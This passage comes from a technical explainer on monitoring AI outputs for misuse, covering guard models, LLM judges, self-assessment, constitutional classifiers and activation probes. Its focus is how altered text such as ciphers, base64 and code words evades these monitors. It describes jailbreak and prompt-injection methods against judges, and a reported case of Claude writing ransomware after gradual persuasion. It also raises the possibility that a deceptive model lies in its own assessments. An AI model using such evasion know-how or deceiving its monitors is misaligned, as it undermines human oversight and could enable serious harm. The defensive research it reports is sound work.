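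Oblakov and colleagues tried six more rounds of additional training data, but none reduced both false alarms and missed harmful requests on altered text. They rejected one round that cut false alarms on a set of harmless prompts that sound dangerous from 61% to 20% but increased the share of altered harmful requests that the guard missed from 9.7% to 11.6%. They also considered using a model with 32 billion parameters as a teacher, but it raised false alarms on 82.7% of a sample of harmless requests typed in the wrong keyboard layout, compared with 25.3% for their own guard. All the guards they trained had 0.6 billion parameters, so they didn't test whether a larger guard trained on the same data would avoid the trade-off.

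The guard's written policy may be part of the difficulty. It lists using leet or base64 to hide a request as a type of attack, which could lead the guard to treat altered text as evidence of an attack. The training examples are meant to teach the guard that altered form alone is not evidence of one.

One result supports altering responses as well as prompts during training. When the developers removed altered responses from an earlier version's training data, the guard performed worse on seven of eight types of altered harmless request and caught no more of the altered harmful ones. They did not test the guard on altered responses, and its results on normal responses show why prompt tests are a poor substitute. It flagged 4.3% of safe responses in one Russian test set. In a set that the developers had kept aside until the end, it flagged 40 of 71 safe replies to people who had tried to manipulate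 a model. These replies were often written in character as part of a role-play.

### Reading characters, bytes or pixels

Another remedy is to replace the word pieces with vectors computed from each word's characters. Kurita and colleagues built a model that does this and then adjusts each vector using the surrounding words. During training, they damaged 70% of the words and had the model predict the originals. The surrounding words are necessary because an altered word can match a real one. For example, "duck" may be a disguised swear word, but not in a sentence about a duck on a pond. A classifier then used the repaired vectors to detect toxic comments.

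| Test comments | Toxic comments caught, BERT | Toxic comments caught, character model |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 91.4% | 89.4% |
| Altered words | 60.8% | 64.2% |
| Altered words, after training the classifier on such words | 69.7% | 70.6% |
| Harmless phrases added | 88.2% | 81.0% |

The character model gained 3.4 points on altered words and lost 7.2 points on comments with added phrases. Because the two models made different mistakes, averaging their scores worked better than using either alone. On comments with both kinds of change, the average caught 79.9% after training on such comments, while BERT caught 76.5% and the character model 73.3%.

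Reading characters was not enough by itself. ELMo, an older language model that also builds its vectors from characters, had not learned to repair damaged words. Without training on altered comments, a classifier based on ELMo caught 88.7% of the original toxic comments and 56.9% of those with both kinds of change. The character model with repair training caught 89.4% and 59.7%, respectively. Repair training does not require a list of the words that users will alter, but developers still have to anticipate the kinds of alteration.

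A byte model reads text as bytes, the numbers a computer uses to store it. A byte has only 256 possible values, so no spelling can fall outside the vocabulary, and changing one letter leaves the bytes of the others intact. Look-alike letters remain a problem. In UTF-8, the usual encoding on the web, the Latin "a" takes one byte and the Cyrillic "а" takes two different ones, so the model has to learn from examples that they look the same. It also has to process several bytes for each ordinary token, which means monitoring long responses takes more compute.

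A pixel model first turns the text into an image. The two letters then look nearly identical, and characters that people can't see disappear from the model's input too. Seth and colleagues trained their legibility model on pictures of words, and its success suggests that images preserve useful information, although that model was also given the original word for comparison.

Rendering text as an image does not undo every alteration. Base64 is just as unfamiliar in an image, and a sound-alike spelling may look different from the word it replaces. None of these models helps with agreed substitute words, because those words are already spelled normally.

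## How language models used as judges respond to altered text

A trained classifier mostly recognizes alterations that resemble its training examples. An LLM judge's training covers more, because general language models learn from a huge amount of text that includes typing errors, leet, base64, many languages and explanations of how codes work. Its operator only has to describe what to look for. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* describes the company's real-time monitors as prompted or specially fine-tuned Claude models that run during the main conversation.

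### From instructions to a verdict

A judge receives instructions along with the transcript it assesses. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) reprints the template for Selene Mini, an 8-billion-parameter model trained to evaluate text in general. The template contains the user's request, the response, the question "Is this response harmful?" and a short definition of each possible answer. The judge must write out its reasoning before answering "Yes" or "No".

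Writing out its reasoning helps a judge handle altered text. Suppose an operator tells a judge to flag any response that gives a library's closing time, and the response is "Th3 l1brary cl0ses at n1ne". The judge can first write that this means "The library closes at nine", then base its verdict on the ordinary English sentence. It can do the same with "The bakery sleeps at nine" if the transcript includes the message that set up the code.

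A judge that doesn't write out its reasoning must work out what the text means and assess it in the computation that produces the first word of its verdict. That is probably easy for light leet. A long passage in base64 is harder because the judge has to convert every four characters into three letters of the original. Written reasoning gives the judge room to decode the text first, but it makes each verdict slower and more expensive and leaves the operator less room to adjust the threshold.

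An operator can rewrite a judge's instructions in minutes, for example to add that odd spelling alone is not a sign of harm, but the judge may not follow them. Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) tested 13 general and safety-specific judges in *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*. The judges could learn from new information, but were unlikely to change their verdicts when the context or the definition of safety differed from their existing assumptions. That could be a problem when people agree to substitute one word for another, because the word's meaning in the conversation contradicts its usual one.

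Operators can also run a judge over old transcripts. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic did this after a misapplied setting disabled blocking and logging. It prompted Claude Sonnet 5 to look for harmful biological content in every user message from the affected period. The judge flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic traced 757 to its own teams and all but 62 of the others to deliberate safety testing. Staff read those 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. Since the judge read only the users' messages, it could have missed an altered answer to an innocent-looking request.

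### The gap between judge and model

A judge can protect against altered answers only if it can read whatever the monitored model can write. Let *W* be the set of written forms the model can produce, *U* the forms whose meaning a user can recover, with or without software, and *J* the forms the judge can read. The unprotected forms are those in both *W* and *U* but not in *J*, written (*W* ∩ *U*) \ *J*.

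A judge much weaker than the model is likely to be unable to read many forms of altered text that the model can write and people can recover. For example, if the model writes fluent base64 and a small judge cannot decode it, the user can still paste the answer into a free decoder. Forms that the model writes too badly for anyone to recover do not matter. However, *W*, the set of forms the model can write, can grow with each new version, so a judge that could read everything the previous version wrote may no longer be adequate.

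A judge as capable as the model narrows the gap but may not close it, because the judge has to give its verdict in a single token, while the model may have written its answer over thousands. The judge also needs to see the earlier conversation to understand any substitute words agreed on there.

Developers can use harmless sentences to find forms of altered text that the model can write but the judge can't read. They ask the model to write a sentence in each form, ask the judge to restate it plainly, and compare the result with the original. This shows whether a judge that missed an altered text failed to read it or read it and judged it acceptable. Better reading ability would help only with the first problem. Letting the judge answer that it could not read a text also helps, because otherwise "safe" can mean either that it found no harm or that it did not understand the text.

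### The BELLS benchmarks

BELLS, a benchmark for monitoring systems, provides some evidence that general models handle unfamiliar forms better than specialized detectors do. *The bitter lesson of misuse detection* (Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn, 2025) compares specialized detectors on the market with general models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3.5. The general models received only the instruction to classify a prompt as harmful or benign. The dataset had 990 direct prompts and more than 5,000 variants, some with altered text and others with a fictional story or with wording that another model had refined.

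The general models scored higher overall. Mariaccia and colleagues found that one specialized product, LLM Guard, did well on some elaborate attacks but detected none of the harmful prompts encoded in base64 or hexadecimal. Some detectors reacted more to the form of a request than to its content. They flagged anything in a familiar attack template, even a request for a hot chocolate recipe, and often passed dangerous questions asked plainly.

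The overall score weighted detection of direct harmful prompts at 25%, detection of disguised harmful prompts at 25%, and false alarms on direct harmless prompts at 50%. It left out disguised harmless prompts, so a judge could have flagged every disguised prompt without losing points.

BELLS-O, the 2026 successor, includes such prompts and also measures speed and cost. For its test of output monitors, Waibl and colleagues used 1,300 prompt-response pairs, 1,000 of them harmful. The table shows the systems with the highest detection rates.

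| System | Type | Harmful responses detected | False-positive rate | Seconds per check | Cost per 1,000 checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3B | General | 96.1% | 6.9% | 0.44 | $0.014 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | Specialized | 95.8% | 0.0% | 0.13 | $0.086 |
| GPT-5.2 | General | 95.4% | 0.0% | 1.12 | $0.950 |
| gpt-oss-120b | General | 94.6% | 0.2% | 0.76 | $0.107 |
| PolyGuard-Qwen | Specialized | 94.3% | 0.3% | 0.37 | $0.243 |

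For plain text, an operator has little reason to pay for a large general judge. No specialized system in this group differed from a general one in detection by a statistically significant amount. At these prices, checking a million responses would cost $950 with GPT-5.2 and $86 with Qwen3Guard. The specialized models become much cheaper when an operator processes many texts at once.

These results don't show which type reads altered answers better, because every response was in ordinary prose. An uncensored model wrote the responses and another paraphrased them. The paraphrasing sometimes removed cautious phrases and made the harm more obvious. The only altered texts in BELLS-O are prompts, including some in leet, base64 and ROT13, which replaces each letter with the one 13 places along in the alphabet.

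General models had a higher median detection rate than specialized detectors on disguised prompts in three of four datasets. The difference was clearer on harmless prompts in the same disguises, where the median false-positive rate was 14.2% for general models and 50.4% for specialized ones. Waibl and colleagues suggest that general models rely on broad understanding, while many specialized detectors respond to surface features that attacks share with harmless prompts. These figures also include disguises such as role-play, so they do not measure the advantage on altered text alone.

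ASCII art is an exception to the general pattern. It forms large letters from rows of keyboard characters. A person can read the letters at a glance, but a language model receives the rows as a long sequence of symbols. General models detected a median of 10.1% of harmful prompts written this way, and specialized systems detected a median of 43.1%. The two detectors that reliably caught harmful ASCII art also flagged most of the harmless ASCII art, so they had probably learned to react to the form. The danger for output monitoring depends on how well the monitored model can write a useful answer in ASCII art.

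Newer or larger judges did not reliably catch more disguised harmful prompts. Claude Sonnet 4.6 detected 77.7% of them and its predecessor 76.6%, although its false-positive rate was much lower (14.4% compared with 25.6%). GPT-5.4 raised fewer false alarms than GPT-5.2 but also detected less, 86.4% compared with 90.5%. The open model gpt-oss was an exception, as its 120-billion-parameter version detected 88.2% and its 20-billion-parameter version 67.3%. These figures do not show how often a judge missed a prompt because it could not read the text, so a developer still needs to test reading separately.

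### Verdicts that change with style

A judge may give a different verdict when the same information is written in another style, even if it reads every word correctly. Eiras and colleagues tested this with four specialized safety-judgement models, which count as guard models here. They took 50 harmful and 50 harmless responses from a public dataset and had another language model rewrite each one as a bulleted list, a news report and a story. New human labels for the rewritten responses matched the original labels at least 99% of the time.

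| Guard model | Harmful responses missed, original | Bulleted list | News report | Story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 12% | 14% | 24% | 36% |
| ShieldGemma | 50% | 48% | 52% | 70% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 4% | 2% | 4% | 2% |
| WildGuard | 2% | 2% | 2% | 12% |

With only 50 harmful responses, each one accounts for two percentage points, so the small differences mean little. The largest difference, for the HarmBench classifier on stories, is 12 more missed responses. That classifier's false-positive rate also fell on stories, from 22% to 14%, so part of the change was a general shift towards "safe", which a lower threshold could partly offset. Llama Guard's false-positive rate rose instead, from 12% to 18%. An operator who adjusted the threshold to suit stories would have to do so separately for each monitor, and might make that monitor worse on other text.

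These rewrites did not change the spelling, so a spelling corrector would not change them. Testers should therefore vary the style of an answer as well as its characters.

A text's style can also inflate a monitor's test score. In an early run of BELLS-O, a small Mistral model used as a judge detected about 97% of harmful prompts, well ahead of the other systems. Waibl and colleagues were suspicious because an uncensored Mistral model had written some of the prompts. After they had another model paraphrase those prompts, the judge's detection rate fell to 94%, while no other system's score changed much. They think the judge had picked up statistical traces of a related model's writing. A developer who generates altered test texts with a model related to the judge could also overestimate the judge's ability.

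Because judges follow instructions, they may also follow instructions in the text they assess. When Eiras and colleagues added a passage addressed to the judge, the miss rates of the four guard models rose by at most two percentage points, but Selene Mini's accuracy fell from 89% to 10%. It passed 90% of harmful responses and flagged 90% of harmless ones, so the passage seems to have reversed its answers more than it made the judge lenient. Because Selene Mini is a small model from early 2025, its results are a poor guide to how often a current large model would fail. The risk still applies to altered text, because a judge that can decode a disguised answer can also decode instructions hidden in it.

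### Asking the model that answered

Using the model as its own judge can give the judge the same reading ability as the model. Anthropic does this with a method called self-assessment, described in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026). After each response, the system adds a short instruction asking Claude to assess the conversation. Claude then states whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request, what kind of harm, and whether it refused. It also gives a priority score for human review and a one-sentence explanation. The user doesn't see this exchange, and it doesn't become part of the later conversation.

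A separate judge would have to process the whole transcript again. When a model assesses itself, its key-value cache already holds the intermediate calculations for the text so far, so the system has to process only the new instruction and a few output tokens. *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, puts the extra computing at less than 2%.

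Claude's self-assessment relies on training as well as instructions, so it falls between an LLM judge and a trained guard model. According to 凤凰网, Anthropic had a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, write example assessments based on detailed safety rules, then trained Claude to imitate them. A second stage of training rewarded assessments for following the format, identifying violations and refusals, choosing the right category and subcategory, and giving a priority close to the stronger model's. In one experiment, Anthropic left all examples of cyberattacks or of financial fraud out of the training data. Claude still caught at least 80% of the fraud, which suggests it was applying a general understanding of harm.

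Zhang and colleagues report that, at a false-positive rate of 1%, self-assessment on Claude Fable 5 caught 78% of the conversations that a stronger prompted model had judged potentially harmful. Among the high-priority conversations, it caught 94%. These rates are measured against another model's verdicts, so they don't account for harm that both models missed, including any harmful text altered in a way that neither could read.

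In a separate comparison of four model sizes at the same false-positive rate, the smallest model caught about 16% of violations and the largest 96%, according to 凤凰网. That fits the argument against weak judges, although the test covered misuse in general, not altered text specifically. Self-assessment likely has two advantages for altered text. The model that wrote an answer in an unusual form can probably read it, and it has already seen any message that set up a code.

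Anthropic uses the assessments mainly to find accounts to investigate. 凤凰网 reports that the system groups the flags by organization each night, and that accounts with several serious flags in a day go to the safety team. The method, in use since June 2026, led Anthropic to more than 100,000 serious violations involving child abuse by a single API customer. In September, it helped uncover a group that was automating investment scams.

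### Whether a persuaded model can judge itself

Self-assessment is less independent than review by a separate model. O'Shei (2026) points out in *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context* that a small moderation model may understand less, but the prompt that got the main model to comply has not influenced it. In self-assessment, the same model, with the same conversation in its context, has to recognize what it has just failed to refuse. If a user's justification led the model to treat a request as legitimate, the model may repeat that justification in its verdict.

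There is evidence that a model can answer a prompt and still judge it harmful. Mariaccia and colleagues asked models whether prompts were harmful and separately gave them the same prompts to answer. The verdict and the behaviour disagreed on about 30% of prompts for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and on more than half for Mistral Large and Grok-2. In many of these cases, the model answered a question that it had classified as harmful. However, the models gave their verdicts without a persuasive conversation in front of them, and O'Shei's worry is about the effect of such a conversation.

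凤凰网's *难怪Claude突然封号！Anthropic自曝：你聊的每句话，它都在后台悄悄举报* (2026) describes an example from Anthropic in which a user presented a request as part of a company security exercise and gradually turned it into a request for ransomware. Claude supplied the code. It then labelled the conversation as a ransomware violation, recorded that it had not refused and gave it the highest priority, 10. This single published example shows that a model can recognize harm after it has cooperated, but not how often it does.

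The overall detection rate is not enough to answer that question either, because it combines conversations that the model refused with those it answered. Suppose that, out of 1,000 harmful conversations, the model refused 800 and answered 200. If self-assessment flagged 90% of the refused conversations and 30% of the answered ones, it would catch 720 + 60 = 780, or 78%, but miss 140 of the 200 in which the user obtained the content. The 94% rate on high-priority cases is somewhat reassuring if answered requests tend to receive higher priorities. A separate detection rate for answered conversations would be much better evidence.

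When a model's assessment of its own responses was used as a live filter, blocking the responses it flagged lowered the attack success rate from 79% to 54%, according to 凤凰网. This stopped only about a third of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. The report's explanation is that attackers who see a block can tell what triggered it and reword the attack. The model may also have judged its responses leniently because the attack had already persuaded it, and the overall rates do not separate the two causes. If the assessment is hidden, the attacker gets no such feedback, but the user has already received the answer.

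Zhang and colleagues describe self-assessment as an additional layer among Anthropic's defences and say it has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods missed. They also expect it to improve as the models do. A more capable model should be able to read more forms of altered text, but it may not be harder to persuade. According to 凤凰网, the method's limitations include blind spots inherited from the model that taught it and the possibility that a model willing to deceive in its answers would also lie in its assessments.

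A separate judge could avoid some of this dependence. A fresh copy of the same model would start with its own instructions, though the transcript it read would still contain the user's arguments. A judge from another developer might miss different things. Mariaccia and colleagues combined the votes of GPT-4o, Grok-2 and Gemini 2.5 and raised the best detection rate from 90% to 94%, but their preliminary test had only 100 prompts, so the gain was at most four prompts. An outside judge also costs more to run and may be worse at reading what the monitored model writes. O'Shei expects operators to keep both self-assessment, for subtle misuse, and fixed controls that the model cannot bypass by argument.

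## How constitutional classifiers check outputs

Constitutional classifiers are one kind of fixed control, which Anthropic trains to recognize a few kinds of dangerous content, mainly help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They are separate from the model they guard and can stop its answer midway. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) described the first generation in *Constitutional Classifiers*. The researchers concentrated on universal jailbreaks because a person without scientific training would need reliable, detailed answers to many questions to make such a weapon, and a single lucky answer would help much less.

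### From written rules to training data

The written rules are called the constitution. The published example, which covers chemical weapons, restricts subjects such as obtaining or producing the most tightly controlled chemicals, and it permits high-school chemistry, soap making and the chemistry of cooking. Sharma and colleagues consider the permitted list essential for limiting wrongful refusals.

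Language models turn these rules into training examples. The researchers used a "helpful-only" model, which is not trained to refuse, to write questions on every subject in the constitution and both harmful and harmless answers to each question. Another model filtered out accidental refusals. To add variety, the researchers translated and paraphrased the examples, changed the instructions around them and rewrote them in the style of known jailbreaks, sometimes combining several changes. They also added attacks invented by a language model and harmless questions written by contractors.

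The altered examples included harmless ones, as in the training of HiveTraceGuard-Pro. In the researchers' experiments, classifiers trained with more alterations were generally more robust. Larger classifiers and more training data also helped. When a new kind of misuse appears, developers can add a rule and generate new examples without collecting real ones.

The first generation of constitutional classifiers had an input filter and an output monitor that read only the response. The monitor could miss a harmful answer written in agreed substitute words. So the researchers also trained the input filter to block prompts that set up a code or asked for an answer nobody could understand without the prompt.

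### A score at every token

The output monitor is a language model with an extra component that scores the answer after each token. The score estimates, from the text so far, the probability that the complete answer will be harmful. If the score exceeds a threshold, the system stops the answer.

For an answer of *T* tokens, let *y* be 1 if the whole answer is harmful and 0 if it is harmless, and let *p*ₜ be the estimate after token *t*. Training minimizes this loss, a number that measures how wrong the estimates are:

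*L* = λ · *L*_NTP + Σₜ BCE(*y*, *p*ₜ)

The sum runs over all *T* tokens. BCE, or binary cross-entropy, equals −log *p*ₜ for a harmful answer and −log(1 − *p*ₜ) for a harmless one. For a harmful answer, an estimate of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11, while an estimate of 0.1 gives a loss of 2.30. *L*_NTP is the usual loss for next-token prediction, weighted by λ. Including it discourages the network from losing its ability to model language as it learns to fit the labels.

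The estimates can fall after the system stops an answer, but the answer does not resume. Suppose the raw estimates for five tokens are 0.05, 0.10, 0.80, 0.30 and 0.20, and the threshold is 0.5. The system stops at the third token, so the lower estimates that follow don't affect what the user sees. A running maximum reflects this by turning the sequence into 0.05, 0.10, 0.80, 0.80 and 0.80. If the answer is harmless, the false alarm at the third token now counts three times in the loss.

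Training on the running maximum alone can be unstable, because at each position only the highest-scoring token so far contributes to learning. Sharma and colleagues therefore blended the two. With *s*ₜ as the raw estimate and *m*ₜ as the highest raw estimate up to token *t*, they used

*p*ₜ = (1 − ω) · *s*ₜ + ω · *m*ₜ

and raised ω from 0 to 1 over the first three quarters of training. The classifier thus started with the raw estimates and finished with the rule that applies in live use.

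### The private programme

Sharma and colleagues first tested a prototype by red teaming, which means inviting people to attack a system to find its weaknesses. They ran a private programme through HackerOne, a company that organizes rewards for finding security flaws. They invited 405 of 800 applicants and estimate that 183 actively took part. Participants could earn up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that got the prototype to answer all ten forbidden questions.

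A language model graded each answer by comparing it with a list of key details from an unguarded model's answers. An answer passed if it earned at least half the unguarded model's average score. None of the 113 submitted reports had passing answers to all ten questions, and nine had passing answers to more than six. When the researchers required about as much detail as the unguarded model gave, no report had more than five passing answers.

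The participants spent more than 3,000 hours on the attempt. That figure is the lower end of an estimate based on usage logs, with a mean of 4,720 hours and a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417. The researchers calibrated the estimate with self-reported hours, so it may be too high.

However, the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. A monitor that refuses so much will also block many attacks, so the result is weak evidence about a system that people could use. The grading also had weaknesses. In some of the best reports, attackers had reworded a question until it was nearly harmless, or drawn out very long answers that happened to contain enough of the listed details.

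A programming error caused what first looked like a universal jailbreak in one report. The system kept sending up to 128 tokens after the output monitor flagged an answer. Token-by-token monitoring protects users only if the surrounding software stops the stream immediately, so developers need to test the whole system as well as the classifier.

### The automated test

The researchers then built a more practical version for chemical weapons. They used smaller classifiers, trained from Claude 3.5 Haiku, to guard Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They also expanded the list of permitted subjects and reset the thresholds. To test this version, they generated about 10,000 jailbreak attempts by combining known methods with ciphers, translations and rewordings. Some used alterations absent from the training data.

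The classifiers cut the share of attempts that succeeded from 86% to 4.4%, according to Anthropic. In a random sample of 5,000 Claude.ai conversations, they raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points (19 conversations), which was not statistically significant. The increase was larger for questions about chemistry. Running the classifiers increased the compute needed to produce answers by 23.7%.

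Sharma and colleagues also compared the classifiers with three LLM judges based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. One judge received only instructions, another reasoned before giving its verdict and the third was given 32 examples. The trained classifiers blocked more attacks than any of the judges, refused less ordinary traffic and cost less to run. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is now an old model, but the result shows that a small model trained for one subject can outperform a larger one that only has instructions.

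Most of these measurements treated each answer as a whole. To check whether the output monitor would act early enough in live use, the researchers cut off each answer at the token where the monitor would have stopped it and had a language model judge the visible part. Harmful text had already appeared in 1.17% of 10,000 attempts. The system never blocked another 3.3% of attempts, though some of those may not have produced a harmful answer.

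A streaming monitor may stop altered text later than plain text. If a word is spread over many tokens, or its meaning becomes clear only at the end of a sentence, the score may rise late. The 1.17% figure covers a mixture of attacks and does not measure this delay for altered answers.

### The public demo

From 3 to 10 February 2025, Anthropic let anyone attack a guarded version of Claude in a public demo. The demo used eight questions about chemical weapons, so its results should be kept separate from those of the private programme. Anthropic counted 339 participants who got past at least one question, and together they held more than 300,000 chats and spent about 3,700 hours.

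No participant cleared all eight questions in the first five days, but four did in the last two days. Anthropic judged that one of them had found a universal jailbreak and another had come close. The most successful methods included using ciphers and encodings and replacing revealing words with innocent ones, so altered answers were a weakness of the first generation of classifiers.

The participants who cleared all eight questions needed at least 33 hours each and 50 on average, according to Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025). After clearing seven, each of them still needed at least three more hours for the last. The demo was easier in some ways than a real attack. An automatic grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, and Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged all week. Outside a demo, the company can look for accounts that repeatedly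 trigger a classifier and retrain the classifiers when a new attack method appears.

Anthropic tested such retraining on about 16,000 prompts from the private programme, split into an earlier and a later half. It had a language model write variations on the earlier attacks, then trained a classifier on them. The success rate of the later attacks fell from 11% to 0.53%. A new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes to train and one to two hours to evaluate, although deploying it could take days. The retrained classifier wrongly flagged 21.5% of the harmless questions in an advanced biology set, up from 17.9%. Some guard models also raised more false alarms after training on altered text.

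When Anthropic began running such classifiers on its products in May 2025, it used smaller ones than in the demo and aimed for fewer false positives. It acknowledged that the deployed system might therefore be less robust than the one people had tested. Slower monitors also examined conversations afterwards, and could use more computing power because no user was waiting.

### Reading the response with its prompt

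In further tests of the first generation, Cunningham and colleagues found that some harmful answers appeared harmless to a monitor without access to the prompt. The input filter had access to the prompt but classified it before there was an answer to check.

The second generation replaced the two classifiers with an exchange classifier. It assesses the prompt first, then checks the answer in batches of tokens as the model writes it, reading each batch together with the conversation so far. It can therefore use an earlier message that set up a code to interpret the answer, and it can reconsider an ambiguous prompt once the answer makes clear what the user was asking for.

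The researchers needed no special training method for the exchange classifier because their standard input filter also worked well in that role. Like self-assessment, the exchange classifier reuses stored calculations, so it does not have to start again with each batch. It still used about 50% more compute than the first-generation pair because the old output monitor was a smaller model.

To compare systems, Cunningham and colleagues again paid people to look for universal jailbreaks. They called an attack a high-risk vulnerability if it answered more than five of eight target questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model. The vulnerability discovery rate is the number of such attacks per thousand queries that the red teamers submitted:

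vulnerability discovery rate = 1,000 × high-risk vulnerabilities ÷ queries

This measure accounts for people attacking some systems much more than others. It is not an attack success rate, because one vulnerability may take thousands of failed queries to find and may then work repeatedly.

Red teamers found 13 high-risk vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries to the first-generation design (0.01871 per thousand queries) and 2 in 226,000 queries to the exchange classifier (0.00885 per thousand). The researchers had set both systems to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT, so the improvement did not come from a stricter threshold. Four of the 13 attacks on the older design got answers to all eight questions, after an average of 27 hours. Only one attack on the exchange classifier did, and it took 100 hours.

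These counts are small. At the older system's rate, 226,000 queries would produce about four vulnerabilities. If discoveries were independent random events, an exchange classifier that was no better would still have about a one-in-five chance of showing two or fewer. The case for the exchange classifier therefore rests partly on its design, which gives it information that an output-only monitor lacks.

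### Two stages

The next version reduced compute with a cascade, the two-stage design in which a light classifier escalates about 10% of traffic. The first classifier was about a third the size of the second. If reading one exchange with the larger classifier takes 1 unit of compute, the cascade takes about 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 units per exchange. The light classifier accounts for 77% of that, although it makes none of the final decisions. Together with newer models and more efficient software, the cascade reduced compute to less than a fifth of what the single exchange classifier used.

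The arrangement has a weakness with altered text. The larger classifier checks an answer only if the smaller one flags it, so a harmful answer altered in a way the smaller one cannot recognize may pass without further inspection. For example, if the first stage escalates 95% of harmful answers and the second flags 95% of those, the cascade catches about 90%. If an alteration lowers the first stage's rate to 50%, the cascade can catch at most half of the harmful answers, however accurate the second stage is. The researchers therefore set the first threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of harmful examples from their own tests.

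Red teamers found five high-risk vulnerabilities in 569,000 queries to the cascade, almost the same rate as for the single exchange classifier. No attack in the paid programme got the system to answer all eight questions in as much detail as an unguarded model. However, Cunningham and colleagues report that experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for this system using automated tools and considerable effort, so the programme's results do not show what the most skilled attackers can achieve.

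### Probes inside the model

The guarded model computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for each token it reads or writes. An activation probe turns them into a score with a single weighted sum:

*z*ₜ = *W* · ψₜ + *b*

Here ψₜ contains the activations at token *t* from all layers of the network, and *W* and *b* are the weights and offset that the probe learns. Applying σ to *z*ₜ gives a probability, as in the legibility model. The probe adds little computation because the guarded model has already computed the activations. In an example from Cunningham and colleagues, a probe on an open model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion.

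A score based on one token can jump at an alarming but harmless word. During training, the researchers averaged the scores of the latest 16 tokens. In live use, they replaced this with a moving average that updates a single stored number:

new average = γ · current score + (1 − γ) · previous average

A small γ makes the average change slowly, so one odd token has little effect, but a run of suspicious tokens still raises the average. Too much smoothing also hurts performance, and a window of about 16 tokens worked best in the tests.

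The other change concerned the loss. Each training exchange has one label for the whole text, but a harmful answer often begins harmlessly. If a harmful answer and a harmless one share the same opening, the usual loss pushes the probe towards a score of 0.5 throughout that opening, even though it contains nothing harmful. The researchers instead gave more weight to tokens where the probe already saw signs of harm. With *z̄*ₜ as the averaged score, the weight of token *t* is

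*w*ₜ = exp(*z̄*ₜ/τ) ÷ Σₖ exp(*z̄*ₖ/τ)

and the loss is the sum of *w*ₜ · BCE(*y*, σ(*z̄*ₜ)). The temperature τ controls how sharply the weights favour the highest scores. The researchers set it to 1. The table applies the formula to an invented answer with three positions.

| | Start | Middle | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged score | −4 | −3 | 3 |
| Estimated probability of harm | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.95 |
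| Weight | 0.1% | 0.2% | 99.7% |
| Loss before weighting, if the answer is harmful | 4.02 | 3.05 | 0.05 |
| Loss before weighting, if the answer is harmless | 0.02 | 0.05 | 3.05 |

If the answer is harmful, the weighted loss is only 0.06, compared with 2.37 for an ordinary average, so training does not penalize the probe for its low scores on the harmless opening. If the answer is harmless, the weighted loss is 3.04, because the confident false alarm at the end gets nearly all the weight. This large penalty suits streaming, where one false alarm is enough to stop an answer.

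Cunningham and colleagues tested a probe on Claude Sonnet 4 with about 7,000 exchanges from red teamers whose work was not in the training data. About 1.4% of the attacks succeeded, almost as few as with a separate classifier trained from Claude Haiku 4.5. Removing the smoothing, removing the weighting, and using fewer layers each made the probe perform worse. However, the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests.

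The probe and the separate classifier worked better together than either did alone. Their scores were less correlated than those of two separate classifiers, which suggests that the probe and classifier rely on partly different evidence. An answer whose wording misleads the classifier may still leave a recognizable pattern in the activations of the model that wrote it. The researchers used the test data to choose how to weight the two scores, so the measured gain may be slightly too large, although equal weighting did nearly as well.

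### Comparing the four systems

The final system uses a probe as its first stage. In a trial on a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, the probe passed about 5.5% of exchanges to a separate exchange classifier. The system then combined the two scores, weighting the probe at 0.55 and the classifier at 0.45. Red teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours testing the system and found one high-risk vulnerability, after 30 hours' work. Nobody in the programme found a universal jailbreak.

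| System | Cost relative to first generation | Queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Vulnerabilities per thousand queries | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-generation design | 100% | 695,000 | 13 | 0.01871 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 226,000 | 2 | 0.00885 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8% | 569,000 | 5 | 0.00878 | 0.036% |
| Final system with probe | 3.5% | 198,000 | 1 | 0.00505 | 0.050% |

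The computing figures in the table cover only the safeguards. Anthropic estimates that the final system adds roughly 1% to the computing needed to run Claude Opus 4. The first-generation design's 0.073% refusal rate comes from a later version than the one that refused an extra 0.38% of conversations, so most of the reduction in refusals came before the exchange classifier was introduced. The final system refused somewhat more traffic than the two intermediate ones. All four refusal rates include justified refusals, so the false-positive rates are almost certainly no higher.

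The reduction in compute is much better established than the final improvement in robustness. The final system had only one recorded vulnerability, so one more would double its discovery rate and one fewer would reduce it to zero. There is somewhat stronger evidence that reading the prompt and response together helps. The three systems that do this had a combined 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the older design.

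The campaigns also differed. The first-generation design guarded Claude Sonnet 3.7, the exchange classifier and the cascade guarded Claude Opus 4, and the final system guarded Claude Sonnet 4.5. Before testing the last two systems, Cunningham and colleagues replaced four of the eight questions, raised the top reward to $35,000 and gave participants practice questions with their grading criteria. The larger reward and the practice questions probably made the red teamers more effective, which would make the later rates more impressive, but the new questions may have been easier or harder than the old ones. Outside experts had also found universal jailbreaks for the cascade despite its good result in the programme, so the final system could have them too.

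### Probes on enciphered text

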